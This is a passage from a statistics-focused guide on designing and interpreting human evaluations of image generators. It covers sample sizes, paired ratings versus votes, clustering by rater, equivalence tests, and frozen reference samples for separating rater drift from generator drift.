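Much of the spread in ratings may have nothing to do with drift. Some prompts lead to good portraits from any generator, and some raters are strict with everything. If the same rater judges last year's and this year's portraits for the same prompt, both effects cancel when the analyst subtracts one rating from the other. With a correlation of ρ between the two ratings, the number of pairs needed is

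n = 2 × (1 − ρ) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

A vote between the two portraits cancels the common part, as in the version of Thurstone's formula for correlated errors. The numbers for a difference of 0.2 are as follows.

| Variance common to both samples | Unpaired ratings, per set | Paired ratings, per set | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 390 | 390 | 620 |
| 50% | 390 | 200 | 310 |
| 80% | 390 | 80 | 130 |

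When half the variance is common, votes take 310 answers, while ratings would take about 390 in total if paired and 780 if unpaired. Most of the votes' advantage over unpaired ratings therefore comes from the pairing. With pairing, the relative efficiency of votes and ratings is the same as before.

A pilot can show how much of the variance pairing would remove. In a worked example from the tutorial *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, differences in participants' general level account for 29% of the variance and differences among items for 6%. Pairing on both participants and items would remove about 35% of the variance, reducing the number of ratings needed from 390 to about 255.

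### When comparing is less noisy than scoring

These calculations assume that people are equally precise in both formats. Shah, Parekh and colleagues tested this assumption in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014), using seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk. For each task, they randomly assigned 100 people either to give a number for each item or to say which of two items had the larger number. To measure both groups the same way, they turned the scores into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive items a person had scored higher, and counted a tie as half an error.

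| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
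| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing was faster and more accurate in every task. Taglines and search results have no correct answers, so "error" there means disagreement among participants, and the advantage was small. Judging the naturalness of skin is probably closer to these two tasks than to estimating distances.

Still, a comparison carries less information than a score, so making fewer errors with comparisons doesn't guarantee better estimates. Shah and colleagues worked out when comparisons give more accurate estimates. If people score k items n times in total with noise σ, the average squared error per item is kσ²/n. The error from comparisons falls at the same rate, so the better format depends on how noisy each format is, not on how many judgements or items there are. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) reaches the same conclusion.

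The team can't use the theory to find the point where one format becomes better than the other, because the upper and lower limits that Shah and colleagues derive for the error from comparisons differ by a factor of at least 400,000. Their practical advice to try both formats on a few items with known answers is more useful. The team could use photographs with known amounts of smoothing.

They also estimated the true values from five people's answers at a time. Comparisons gave a much smaller squared error than scores for distances (0.168 against 0.330) and a somewhat smaller one for piano notes (0.444 against 0.508). For spelling mistakes, where the two formats were similarly noisy, scores gave a very slightly smaller error (0.350 against 0.358). Listening tests also suggest that neither format is always better. *Experimental evaluation of MOS, AB and BWS listening test designs* (Wells,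 Aldana Blanco and colleagues, 2024) concludes that ratings, pairwise choices and best-worst choices are broadly equally valid, and that ratings may not be the fastest.

Shah and colleagues' results concern only relative positions. Their model sets the sum of all qualities to zero, and they rescaled both the estimates and the true values to run from −1 to 1 before measuring the error. If everyone had underestimated every distance by half, the error would have been the same. The advantage of comparisons in these experiments is therefore not evidence that comparisons can detect a shift in quality shared by all items.

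The analysis also shows that if only one compared pair connects two groups of generators, the number of votes needed for a given precision grows by a factor roughly proportional to the number of generators. A team that links this year's generators to last year's should therefore spread its votes over several pairs that span the two years.

### When ratings are not independent

In the study by Shen and colleagues, annotators rated 8.2% of the base model's images excellent for realism, but only 5.3% of those from the version trained with DanceGRPO. Five people judged the images for each of 500 prompts, giving 2,500 ratings per version. Dividing the difference by its standard error gives

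z = (0.082 − 0.053) / √(2 × 0.0675 × 0.9325 / n)

where 0.0675 is the average of the two shares. With n = 2,500, z is about 4, which is overwhelming evidence of a loss. But if the raters of each image always agreed, the study would contain only 500 independent ratings per version, and z would be about 1.8, just short of significance.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures this agreement, from 0 for none beyond chance to 1 for complete agreement. With m ratings per image, the design effect is

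1 + (m − 1) × ICC

and dividing the number of ratings by it gives the equivalent number of independent ones.

| ICC | Design effect | Equivalent independent ratings | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2,500 | 4.1 |
| 0.3 | 2.2 | 1,140 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 830 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 5 | 500 | 1.8 |

On this account, the loss is significant unless the ICC is above 0.84. A mixed-effects model estimates the agreement from the data instead of assuming it. For these ratings it could take the form

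Φ⁻¹(P(excellent)) = a + b × v + prompt + image + rater + sensitivity × v

where v is 0 for the base model and 1 for the trained version, and b is the average change. The other terms have these meanings:

- "Prompt" is how easily a prompt leads to an excellent rating under either version.
- "Image" is what raters agree on about one particular image.
- "Rater" is a person's general leniency.
- "Sensitivity" is how much more or less than average a person notices the change.

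The model estimates how much each of these terms varies. If images vary little beyond what the prompt explains, the five ratings are nearly independent and z is close to 4. As that variation grows, z falls towards 1.8. The effects of the prompt and of a rater's leniency largely cancel if the same people judge both versions on the same prompts.

Differences in sensitivity between annotators don't cancel, and only ten took part. Suppose the loss averages 2.9 points but varies between annotators with a standard deviation of 4 points. This variation alone gives the ten-person average a standard error of 4/√10, or about 1.3 points. With an ICC of 0.3, z would fall from 2.8 to about 1.8, and greater variation could lower it further. The published percentages aren't enough to measure this variation, because fitting the model requires the individual ratings, labelled by annotator and image.

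The *Audio Turing Test* (2025), a study of how humanlike synthetic Chinese speech sounds, fitted a model of this kind. Raters' general tendencies had a standard deviation of 0.234, on a scale where one of the better systems averaged 0.387. Their leanings towards particular systems had a standard deviation of 0.108. With ten raters, those leanings alone would produce a standard error of 0.048 in the estimated difference between two systems, however many clips each rater heard. With 100 raters, it would be 0.015.

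An analyst can also use a cluster bootstrap, which allows for clustering without a model. The analyst draws raters at random with replacement, keeping all of each rater's ratings, until the new dataset is the size of the original, and then calculates the mean. After thousands of repetitions, the spread of the means estimates the standard error. Camp and colleagues checked this method against their repeated tests.

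| | Ratings | Pairwise comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Actual average change between original and repeat | 0.068 | 0.050 |
| Change expected if judgements were independent | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| Change expected from the cluster bootstrap | 0.069 | 0.045 |

The ordinary formula understated the error of ratings by a factor of 2.8. Since precision grows with the square root of the number of judgements, the roughly 1,000 ratings in each test were only as precise as about 120 independent ones. The formula understated the error of comparisons by less, perhaps because a rater's leniency cancels within each pair. Comparisons also reproduced differences between systems better. The correlation between original and repeat was 0.975 for comparisons and 0.835 for differences between separate rating tests.

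The pattern is similar for text. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) simulated comparisons between models using ratings of offensive or unsafe text. On one dataset, accounting for the same people rating a whole batch of comments raised the number of ratings needed from 500 to 2,500 on several measures. But clustering by rater doesn't always reduce precision. *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) tested whether a hint helped people in a task with generated images. Resampling whole participants gave an interval no wider than the ordinary formula would for 1,300 independent answers.

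### Published advice on numbers of listeners

Wester, Valentini-Botinhao and Henter (2015), in *Are we using enough listeners?*, found that more than 60% of the speech synthesis studies they counted at a 2014 conference used 20 listeners or fewer. To test whether that was enough, they repeatedly analysed ratings from random subsets of listeners in the Blizzard Challenge 2013. With 30 paid listeners in sound-isolated booths, the ranking of the eleven systems correlated above 0.98 with the ranking from all listeners.

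They recommend at least 30 listeners and 150 ratings for each mean opinion score, and considerably more for online tests. In their data, ratings from online volunteers showed the fewest significant differences for a given number of listeners. Ratings from speech experts showed many, but the experts' rankings agreed less with the overall ranking than the paid listeners' rankings did.

Varadhan and colleagues repeated the procedure with their Hindi MUSHRA ratings. They needed at least 20 listeners for the average correlation with the full ranking to exceed 0.90. With more than 30 listeners and 30 sentences, it was always above 0.95. When both numbers were below 40, adding listeners raised the correlation more than adding sentences did.

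Both studies measured how stable a ranking was, and a ranking can't reveal shared drift. By the baseline formula, 150 independent ratings per set give 80% power only for differences of at least 0.32 standard deviations, and five ratings from each of 30 people are not 150 independent ratings. Thirty raters is a sensible minimum for the portrait team, but it can't replace a power calculation.

### Several tests at once

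If the team tests three attributes in two generators, it runs six tests. If each has a 5% risk of a false alarm and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 26%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each test uses a threshold of 0.83%. Keeping 80% power then takes about 54% more judgements, or 605 ratings per set instead of 390. Comparing eleven generators in all 55 pairs would take 2.2 times as many ratings per set as a single test.

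Cooper and colleagues warn that such corrections can hide real differences. The Holm correction controls the same risk with less loss of power. The analyst sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 5%/6, the next with 5%/5 and so on, and stops at the first one that exceeds its threshold. *Dasheng AudioGen* (2026) used this method for the three comparisons among two audio generators and real recordings. The team can preserve more power by choosing one main attribute in advance and treating the others as exploratory.

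### Showing that nothing has changed

A test that finds no significant change doesn't show that quality stayed the same, because the study may have been too small to detect a change. Cooper and colleagues advise reviewers to be cautious about claims of equivalence based on such results. To support a claim of equivalence, the team needs an equivalence test, which requires first setting the largest change the team would tolerate.

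The team has set that limit at 10 percentage points for the share of portraits with implausibly smooth skin. It runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out a rise of 10 points or more and one to rule out a fall of that size. If both are significant at 5%, the team treats the shares as equivalent within the margin. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the change lies between −10 and +10 points. In the example below, the portraits are independent and each gets one answer.

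| | 100 portraits a year | 300 portraits a year |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth skin last year | 20% | 20% |
| Smooth skin now | 23% | 23% |
| 90% interval for the change, in points | −6.6 to +12.6 | −2.5 to +8.5 |
| Ordinary test finds a change | No | No |
| Equivalence test rules out 10 points | No | Yes |

The smaller study is inconclusive, while the larger one supports the claim that any rise was below 10 points. If the true share stayed at 20%, the equivalence test would need about 275 portraits a year for 80% power, or about 1,100 with a margin of 5 points. Detecting a rise from 20% to 30% takes about 290 a year, so 300 would be enough for both the 10-point equivalence test and detecting that rise. The team could make three portraits from each of its 100 prompts, but would have to account for clustering by prompt.

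The equivalence test must compare this year's portraits with last year's or with photographs, not A with B.

### Real-versus-generated tests near chance

Lee's formula also applies when people try to tell real portraits from generated ones and do barely better than guessing. If d' is 0.2, they will pick the photograph out of a pair 55.6% of the time, and the team needs about 620 pairs to detect the difference from chance. With single pictures, half of them real, raters who favor neither answer will be right 54.0% of the time, and the team needs about 1,240 answers, which is the same number of pictures. Telling an accuracy of 52% from chance would take about 4,900 answers.

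To show instead that people are close to chance, the team needs another equivalence test. When the true accuracy is 50%, about 860 answers are enough to place it within 5 points of chance, and about 5,350 to place it within 2 points. For single pictures and balanced raters, a margin of 5 points still allows a d' of up to 0.25. Both counts assume independent answers, and a design effect of 2 would double them.

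## Running a combined study and reading conflicting results

Once the team knows how many judgements it can collect, it can divide them among several formats. Raters in a preference vote can favour superficial polish, ratings depend on raters' standards, and d' can rise because raters have learned what generated pictures look like. These problems rarely affect every format in the same way, so results from several formats can rule out explanations that a single result could not.

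### An invented study

All the numbers in this study are invented. The developers of A and B have each trained their generator on a reward model, and they still have the untuned versions. The team wants to know whether the training made the generators' phone snapshots of adults look less natural.

The team picks 100 real phone snapshots at random and writes a caption for each. Each of the four generators makes one portrait per caption, and the team keeps the first result. The team converts all 500 pictures to the same size and file format, then randomly assigns 240 raters to four groups of 60.

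| Group | Question | Judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | "Which picture do you prefer?" | 300 votes on each of eight pairings |
| Naturalness | "Which picture looks more like an unedited phone snapshot?" | 300 votes on each of eight pairings |
| Ratings | "How natural does this look as a phone snapshot?" (1–5) | 600 ratings per source, with the photographs unlabelled |
| Real or generated | "Is this a real photograph or a generated picture?" | 600 answers per generator and 2,400 on photographs |

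Both pictures in a pair come from the same caption, and no rater sees the same caption twice.

The groups are separate because people's answers to one question can affect their answers to another. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analysed an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether humans or AI had made 50 artworks. People were 22.1 percentage points more likely to say a human had made a picture if it was their favourite. Separate groups remove any pressure to give matching answers, but raters in the fourth group may still take an attractive portrait for a photograph because they like it.

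Each group also needs its own introduction. *ProxySearch* (2026), a paper on image generation, describes a preference pilot in which raters saw the same opening page as the other groups. The page mentioned edited images, which may have made the raters look for signs of editing.

The votes come out as follows.

| Vote | Preference | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned A over tuned B | 51% | 53% |
| Untuned A over untuned B | 50% | 53% |
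| Untuned A over tuned A | 38% | 74% |
| Untuned B over tuned B | 39% | 74% |
| Photograph over untuned A | 61% | 66% |
| Photograph over untuned B | 61% | 69% |
| Photograph over tuned A | 49% | 86% |
| Photograph over tuned B | 50% | 87% |

The other two groups give these results.

| | Photographs | Untuned A | Untuned B | Tuned A | Tuned B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rating | 4.6 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
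| Called generated | 27% | 50% | 54% | 82% | 84% |
| d' | – | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

If the team had only compared tuned A with tuned B, it would have reported a tie. But each tuned version loses to its untuned version on naturalness, is rated about 0.8 lower, and has a d' 0.9 higher. The vote against photographs also gives tuned A a distance from them of √2 × z(0.86) = 1.5, the same as its d'.

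Even so, raters prefer the tuned portraits to the untuned ones, and like them about as much as they like the photographs. The team can therefore report that both generators now make portraits that are more pleasing but less natural.

A change in raters' standards can't explain this result, because the same people judged tuned and untuned portraits in the same session. The team can attribute the loss to the reward training only if nothing else differs between the versions. If a developer also changed the resolution, for example, that could have caused part of the loss.

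Absolute ratings and relative comparisons will seldom agree neatly in real results. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) compared annotators' ratings of texts judged in pairs with ratings of the same texts judged alone. The two sets were inconsistent in 58% of 500 comparisons. Averages over many samples should agree better than single pairs, but a small conflict between formats needs no special explanation.

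### What each pattern of results supports

Teams often can't have the same raters judge the old and new versions of a generator. Different people judged last year's version and this year's, so the raters' standards may have changed as well as the generator. The table covers changes between two such rounds.

| Result | What it supports | Rival explanation | Cheapest further test |
|---|---|---|---|
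| A and B still tie, ratings fall, d' rises | Both generators have lost naturalness | Raters are stricter and better at spotting generated pictures | Have this year's raters rate last year's stored portraits |
| Preference rises, naturalness falls | The new style is more pleasing but less natural | The new portraits show more attractive people | Score the faces for attractiveness and recount the votes on pairs with similar scores |
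| Ratings hold steady, d' rises | The portraits have a new flaw that the ratings missed | Raters have learned the generated look | Include the stored portraits in a small real-versus-generated test |
| Ratings fall for photographs too | Raters are stricter or more suspicious | The picture files or the test page changed | Compare both with last year's copies, then repeat the old test with a few raters |
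| No format shows a change | Any loss is too small for the study to detect | The study could not have detected even a large loss | Add photographs with a known amount of smoothing |

In the first pattern, a year of seeing generated pictures online could cause both the fall in ratings and the rise in d', so the two may not be independent evidence. Learning can have a large effect. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, a few examples raised people's detection of generated images from 42% to 56%, and their accuracy on real images rose from 78% to 82%, so d' rose from about 0.56 to 1.06. If this year's raters give the stored portraits the same scores as last year's did, learning is unlikely to explain the decline in ratings.

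For the second pattern, there is direct evidence that attractive faces affect votes. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, had 47 people rank sets of four faces. The participants believed all the faces were generated, but half were real photographs. Even among the real photographs, they gave higher ranks to the faces they found more attractive. Asking about "image fidelity/quality" instead of aesthetic preference weakened this bias but did not remove it. In simulated contests based on the fidelity rankings, attractive generated faces finished 117 Elo points above less attractive real ones.

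If attractiveness explains the rise in preference, the developer may be able to keep the appealing faces and restore natural skin. Attractiveness probably doesn't explain the fall in naturalness, since attractive faces should have raised the naturalness votes too.

Conversely, a score can fall when images improve in another respect. Hong and colleagues added a reward for avoiding artifacts, which improved realism but could slightly lower aesthetic scores because the colours were less saturated. Someone who saw only the aesthetic scores would conclude that quality had declined.

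When the portraits' ratings hold steady but d' rises, the team should check the photographs' ratings before paying for another test. If the photographs went up from 4.3 to 4.6 while the portraits stayed at 3.9, the gap has widened and the two formats agree. If the gap hasn't changed, the results still conflict. This could happen if, for instance, a new watermark made the portraits easy to recognise without making them look worse.

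If the photographs' ratings fall, the portraits' raw scores overstate any loss. The real-versus-generated group can show whether suspicion is the cause, because suspicious raters label more photographs as generated. Asking raters about their habits is less reliable. In *Bridging the Gap*, 89% of one group said they tended to choose "AI-generated" when undecided, yet they gave that answer for only about a fifth of the real images.

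The problem in the last row concerns what medical researchers call assay sensitivity. FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001) defines this as a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. Finding two drugs equal doesn't show that a trial had this ability, because careless conduct could have hidden a difference. One remedy is to include a placebo alongside the new drug and a drug known to work. If the drug known to work beats the placebo, the trial was able to detect an effect.

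Smoothed photographs can serve a similar purpose for the portraits. The team should smooth them just enough to match the smallest loss of natural skin texture that matters. If raters notice the smoothing but find no change in A and B, the team has good reason to believe neither generator has lost that much texture. If raters miss the smoothing, they could have missed a similar loss in A or B too, so finding no change is only weak evidence that quality held.

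### Monitoring successive versions

The team can settle several of these conflicts with stored portraits, so it makes sense to include them from the start. Suppose the team tests A each time its developer releases a new version. In every round, raters see the same photographs and the same first-version portraits, mixed with portraits from the current version. These mean ratings are invented.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
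|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen photographs | 4.6 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Frozen portraits from the first version | 4.2 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Portraits from the current version | 4.2 | 3.9 | 3.4 |

In round 2, the current version scores 0.3 lower than in round 1, but so do the frozen portraits, which can't have changed. The raters have become stricter. In round 3, the frozen portraits hold steady and the current version falls by another 0.5, so the generator has become worse. The general formula is

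change in generator = (current now − current before) − (frozen now − frozen before)

From round 1 to round 3, this gives (3.4 − 4.2) − (3.9 − 4.2) = −0.5.

The team needs both kinds of frozen sample. With only the photographs, it would have subtracted a fall of 0.2 in round 2 and reported a false loss of 0.1. Ratings of the photographs fell less because many of them still received a 5 under the stricter standard. Without the photographs, the team would not know how far either version was from a real snapshot. The photographs also help the team work out how the raters have changed. If ratings of the old portraits fall sharply while ratings of the photographs stay the same, raters have probably become more sensitive to the generated look.

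Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, used the same calculation. They had 63 researchers rate AI-generated research ideas in two rounds, and tuned the selection of ideas to the first round's ratings. The average score rose by 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 10, which looked like an improvement. But each researcher had also rated one unchanged human-written idea in both rounds. Its score rose by 0.44, and the corrected change for the AI-generated ideas was −0.16.

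The 95% confidence interval for that change ran from −0.77 to 0.45, so the data are compatible with a real gain of 0.29. One unchanged idea per person is a noisy baseline, and Zhang and colleagues recommend using several. The portrait team should likewise freeze dozens of portraits.

The correction was more precise with the much larger set of votes from Chatbot Arena. Of 18 unchanged language models that Chen, Zheng and Zhu tested, 17 received significantly more "both are bad" votes over time, but only three still showed a significant increase after the correction.

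Speech researchers have long repeated the same benchmarks in their yearly tests. In *The Blizzard Challenge 2009*, King and Karaiskos (2009) describe a listening test that included natural speech and three synthesizers from earlier years as benchmarks. They advise against comparing absolute scores between years, but think that a system's rank relative to these benchmarks may be comparable.

Old scores can't replace having people judge the old samples again. Cooper and Yamagishi (2021), in *How do Voices from Past Speech Synthesis Challenges Compare Today?*, collected new ratings for recordings from past Blizzard Challenges, from a similar series on voice conversion, and from an open-source toolkit. Within each set, the systems kept nearly the same order, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.99, but the new scores typically differed from the old ones by 0.09 to 0.77 points, depending on the set.

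### Choosing samples to rate again

Samples that raters judge in more than one round are called linking samples, and choosing them by their old scores can create false drift. Suppose the team picks portraits that averaged 4.8 last year, from a set with a mean of 4.2. Some of them scored well partly by luck. If the correlation between two ratings of the same portrait is 0.5, their expected mean this year is

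4.2 + 0.5 × (4.8 − 4.2) = 4.5

The scores fall by 0.3 even if neither the raters nor the portraits have changed.

Exam boards have the same difficulty when they score old answers again to check whether markers have become stricter. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, show that a standard paired test can make markers appear stricter, more lenient or unchanged depending only on which old answers the board selects. They recommend scoring some answers twice in the first round. For answers that first received a 4, for example, the analyst then compares the later scores with the second scores from the first round. The portrait team can avoid most of the problem by choosing its linking samples at random.

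### Returning raters and fixed instructions

Inviting the same raters back doesn't guarantee a constant standard. On Chatbot Arena, returning voters became stricter, but newcomers also started out stricter the later they joined. The chance that a newcomer's first vote was "both are bad" rose by 1.25 percentage points with each later month of joining. A team that recruited new raters every year would therefore still see their standard change.

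It is better to keep the same mix of new and returning raters. People who had already voted at least ten times rejected both answers 2.56 percentage points more often than less experienced voters did in the same month. If the share of these experienced voters grew from 20% to 80%, the rejection rate would rise by about 1.5 points even if both groups voted as before.

Returning raters are still useful because they show how consistent one person's ratings are. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one annotator rescored some generated images after six months. The two sets of scores agreed moderately (weighted kappa 0.54), and the annotator seemed to have become more critical of errors in how the images represented people's communities. This result comes from only one person, and similar evidence is scarce. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect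 Genuine Preferences* (2026), people rarely judge the same output twice in the preference datasets that developers use most.

With enough returning raters, an analyst can include changes in how they rate in the statistical model. *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* (Uto, 2022) presents a model that lets each rater's severity vary over time. Returning raters may also remember particular pictures, so the team should fix a large set of pictures in advance and show these raters ones they haven't seen.

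The question, the scale labels, the practice pictures and the proportion of each source should stay the same in every round. If the team has to improve the question, it can randomly give half the raters the old wording and half the new wording for one round. The difference between the two halves' scores shows how much the wording changed them.

Every new version needs a comparison with the first version as well as with the one just before it. Suppose the team accepts any release that raises the share of portraits with implausibly smooth skin by less than 10 percentage points over the previous one. Three releases could each raise that share by 8 points, taking it from 20% to 44%, and all would pass. Medical researchers use the term bio-creep for a similar risk, in which each new drug is only slightly worse than the last approved one but the losses add up.

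When raters become stricter, the change may reflect users' new expectations rather than an error to remove. If users now expect more natural skin in portraits, a developer should know that the old portraits no longer satisfy them. Chen, Zheng and Zhu recommend publishing the current scores alongside scores corrected with frozen samples.

### Judging somebody else's study

Readers of a published study may first have to work out what the researchers did. Otani, Togashi and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation*, surveyed 37 papers and found that many used only automatic measures or described their human evaluation too poorly for others to repeat it.

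A well-described study can still leave naturalness unmeasured. *CSFlow* (2026) had volunteers compare pictures from an image generator and a modified version of it, and choose the one they preferred "in terms of its quality, realism and aesthetics". Pairs in which either picture had obvious errors were removed beforehand. The votes can show which version people preferred when both pictures had no obvious errors, but they can't separate realism from beauty or reveal unnaturalness that the modified version inherited from the original.

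*ProxySearch* asked about naturalness separately. Raters saw two generated pictures, believed one was an edited photograph, and chose the one that looked like an unedited photograph. The paper notes that this doesn't measure realism against real photographs. Shen and colleagues, by contrast, could detect a shared loss because their annotators also rated the base model.

The following checklist covers the main points.

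1. What exactly did the raters answer? A question about preference or overall quality doesn't measure naturalness.
2. How did the researchers choose the samples? If they removed failures or picked the best outputs, the results describe only what was left.
3. Which fixed points did the raters judge? Look for real samples, stored outputs from an older version, or samples with a known fault.
4. Did the same raters judge the fixed points and the new samples in the same round? Scores copied from an earlier study don't count.
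5. Could the format have shown shared drift at all? Imagine that every generator in the study lost the same amount of naturalness. If all the published numbers would stay the same, the study says nothing about shared drift.
6. Could these raters have noticed the loss? The best evidence is that they noticed a known fault of about the same size.
7. Are the results for the fixed points available? A reader needs the photographs' ratings, the votes against them, or the share of them that raters called generated.
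8. Does the conclusion match the measurement? A win over another generator doesn't show that the winner's pictures look real.
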